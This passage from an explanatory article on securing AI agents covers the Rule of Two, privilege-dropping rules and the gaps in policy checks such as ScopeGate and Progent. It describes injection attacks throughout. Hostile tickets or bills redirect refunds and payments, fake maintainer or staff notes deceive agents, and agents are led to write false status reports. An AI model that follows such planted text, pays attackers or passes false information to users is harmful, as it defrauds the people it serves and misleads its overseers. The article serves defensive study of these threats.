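A developer may not want to write detailed policies at all. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in October 2025, restricts the combination of abilities instead. In one session, an agent should have at most two of these three:

- it processes untrusted input
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change something or communicate with the outside

If a task needs all three in the same session, the agent should run only with supervision, such as human approval. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but the rule's third item also covers actions such as payments, so it applies to theft of money as well as data.

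The shop's agent has all three. The shop could have one agent read the tickets and a second agent, which never reads customers' words, issue refunds from the order database. Otherwise a person would have to approve the refunds. Either option gives up some of the automation the shop wanted. Human approval is also vulnerable to the fatigue and repeated requests described above.

David C relays a stricter rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent that had read ticket 318 could then do only what the customer could, which doesn't include issuing refunds. The rule is simple and gives strong protection, but it would rule out much of what companies buy agents for.

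### What these checks miss

**Harmful values that the policy allows.** In the earlier summary example, every argument in the call for the undeserved refund was correct. If the shop had loaded its usual refund policy, ScopeGate would have allowed the payment. A task-bound policy, written for that request, would have blocked it because a summary needs no refunds. But for the request "deal with ticket 318", even a task-bound policy would probably have had to allow refunds, whether or not the complaint was true.

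Mellafe Zuvic replies that ScopeGate contains a compromised model but doesn't fix it. ScopeGate limits what the model can do through the tools it governs, and he doesn't claim that every permitted action is wise. This answer is fair as long as the shop sets its limits by what it can afford to lose.

A tool check doesn't stop the agent from telling its user something false. If a hostile ticket leads the agent to report that a colleague has already approved the new account, the staff member may redirect the refund themselves, with their own authority. Similarly, every attack that beat the task-bound check in Aljumaily and colleagues' tests got the agent to put false information in a status report it was allowed to write.

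Aljumaily and colleagues reply that these remaining attacks do little harm and that human review should deal with them. However, their harm scores depend on the tool, not the content, so any false report gets 3 out of 10. They acknowledge that an operator may need to rate some reports higher. A false pressure reading at an industrial plant, for example, could be much worse than a bad refund. A reviewer can catch a false report only by checking the facts against another source.

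False text can also deceive the agent itself. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, studied text that imitates the trusted parts of a tool's output. For example, an attacker's comment on a code repository can include what looks like a separate comment from the project's maintainer. The text doesn't tell the agent to abandon its task, and the agent keeps doing what the user asked but relies on false information. Against a group of recent defences, imitated data succeeded up to 50% of the time, compared with at most 0.7% for ordinary injected instructions. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports about their agents.

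The fake staff note described earlier is an attack of this kind. A check that looks up approvals in the staff database would ignore the note, but a check that asks a model whether staff have approved the refund might accept it. Choi and colleagues conclude that agents need to separate trusted data from untrusted data, as well as instructions from data.

**Tasks without a policy.** A shop can write rules for refunds because it knows in advance what a proper refund looks like. Rules for "sort out my inbox" are much harder to write because the right recipients and actions depend on messages nobody has read yet. Aljumaily and colleagues list this as a limit of their approach, along with legitimate argument values that come from untrusted text.

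A policy that limits an agent's actions can miss attacks or block legitimate tasks. In a test by Ji and colleagues, a user asked an agent to pay a bill stored in a file, and a language model wrote the policy for Progent. The policy restricted which file the agent could read but not who could receive the money, so hostile text in the bill redirected the payment. A rule against taking the recipient from the bill would have stopped the attack, but it would also have stopped the agent from paying new suppliers whose account details appear only in the bill.

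The Progent paper favours policies written by hand, which stopped more attacks in the same tests, though the people who wrote them knew the tasks. David C suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for jobs where nobody can write a policy and the remaining risk is too high.
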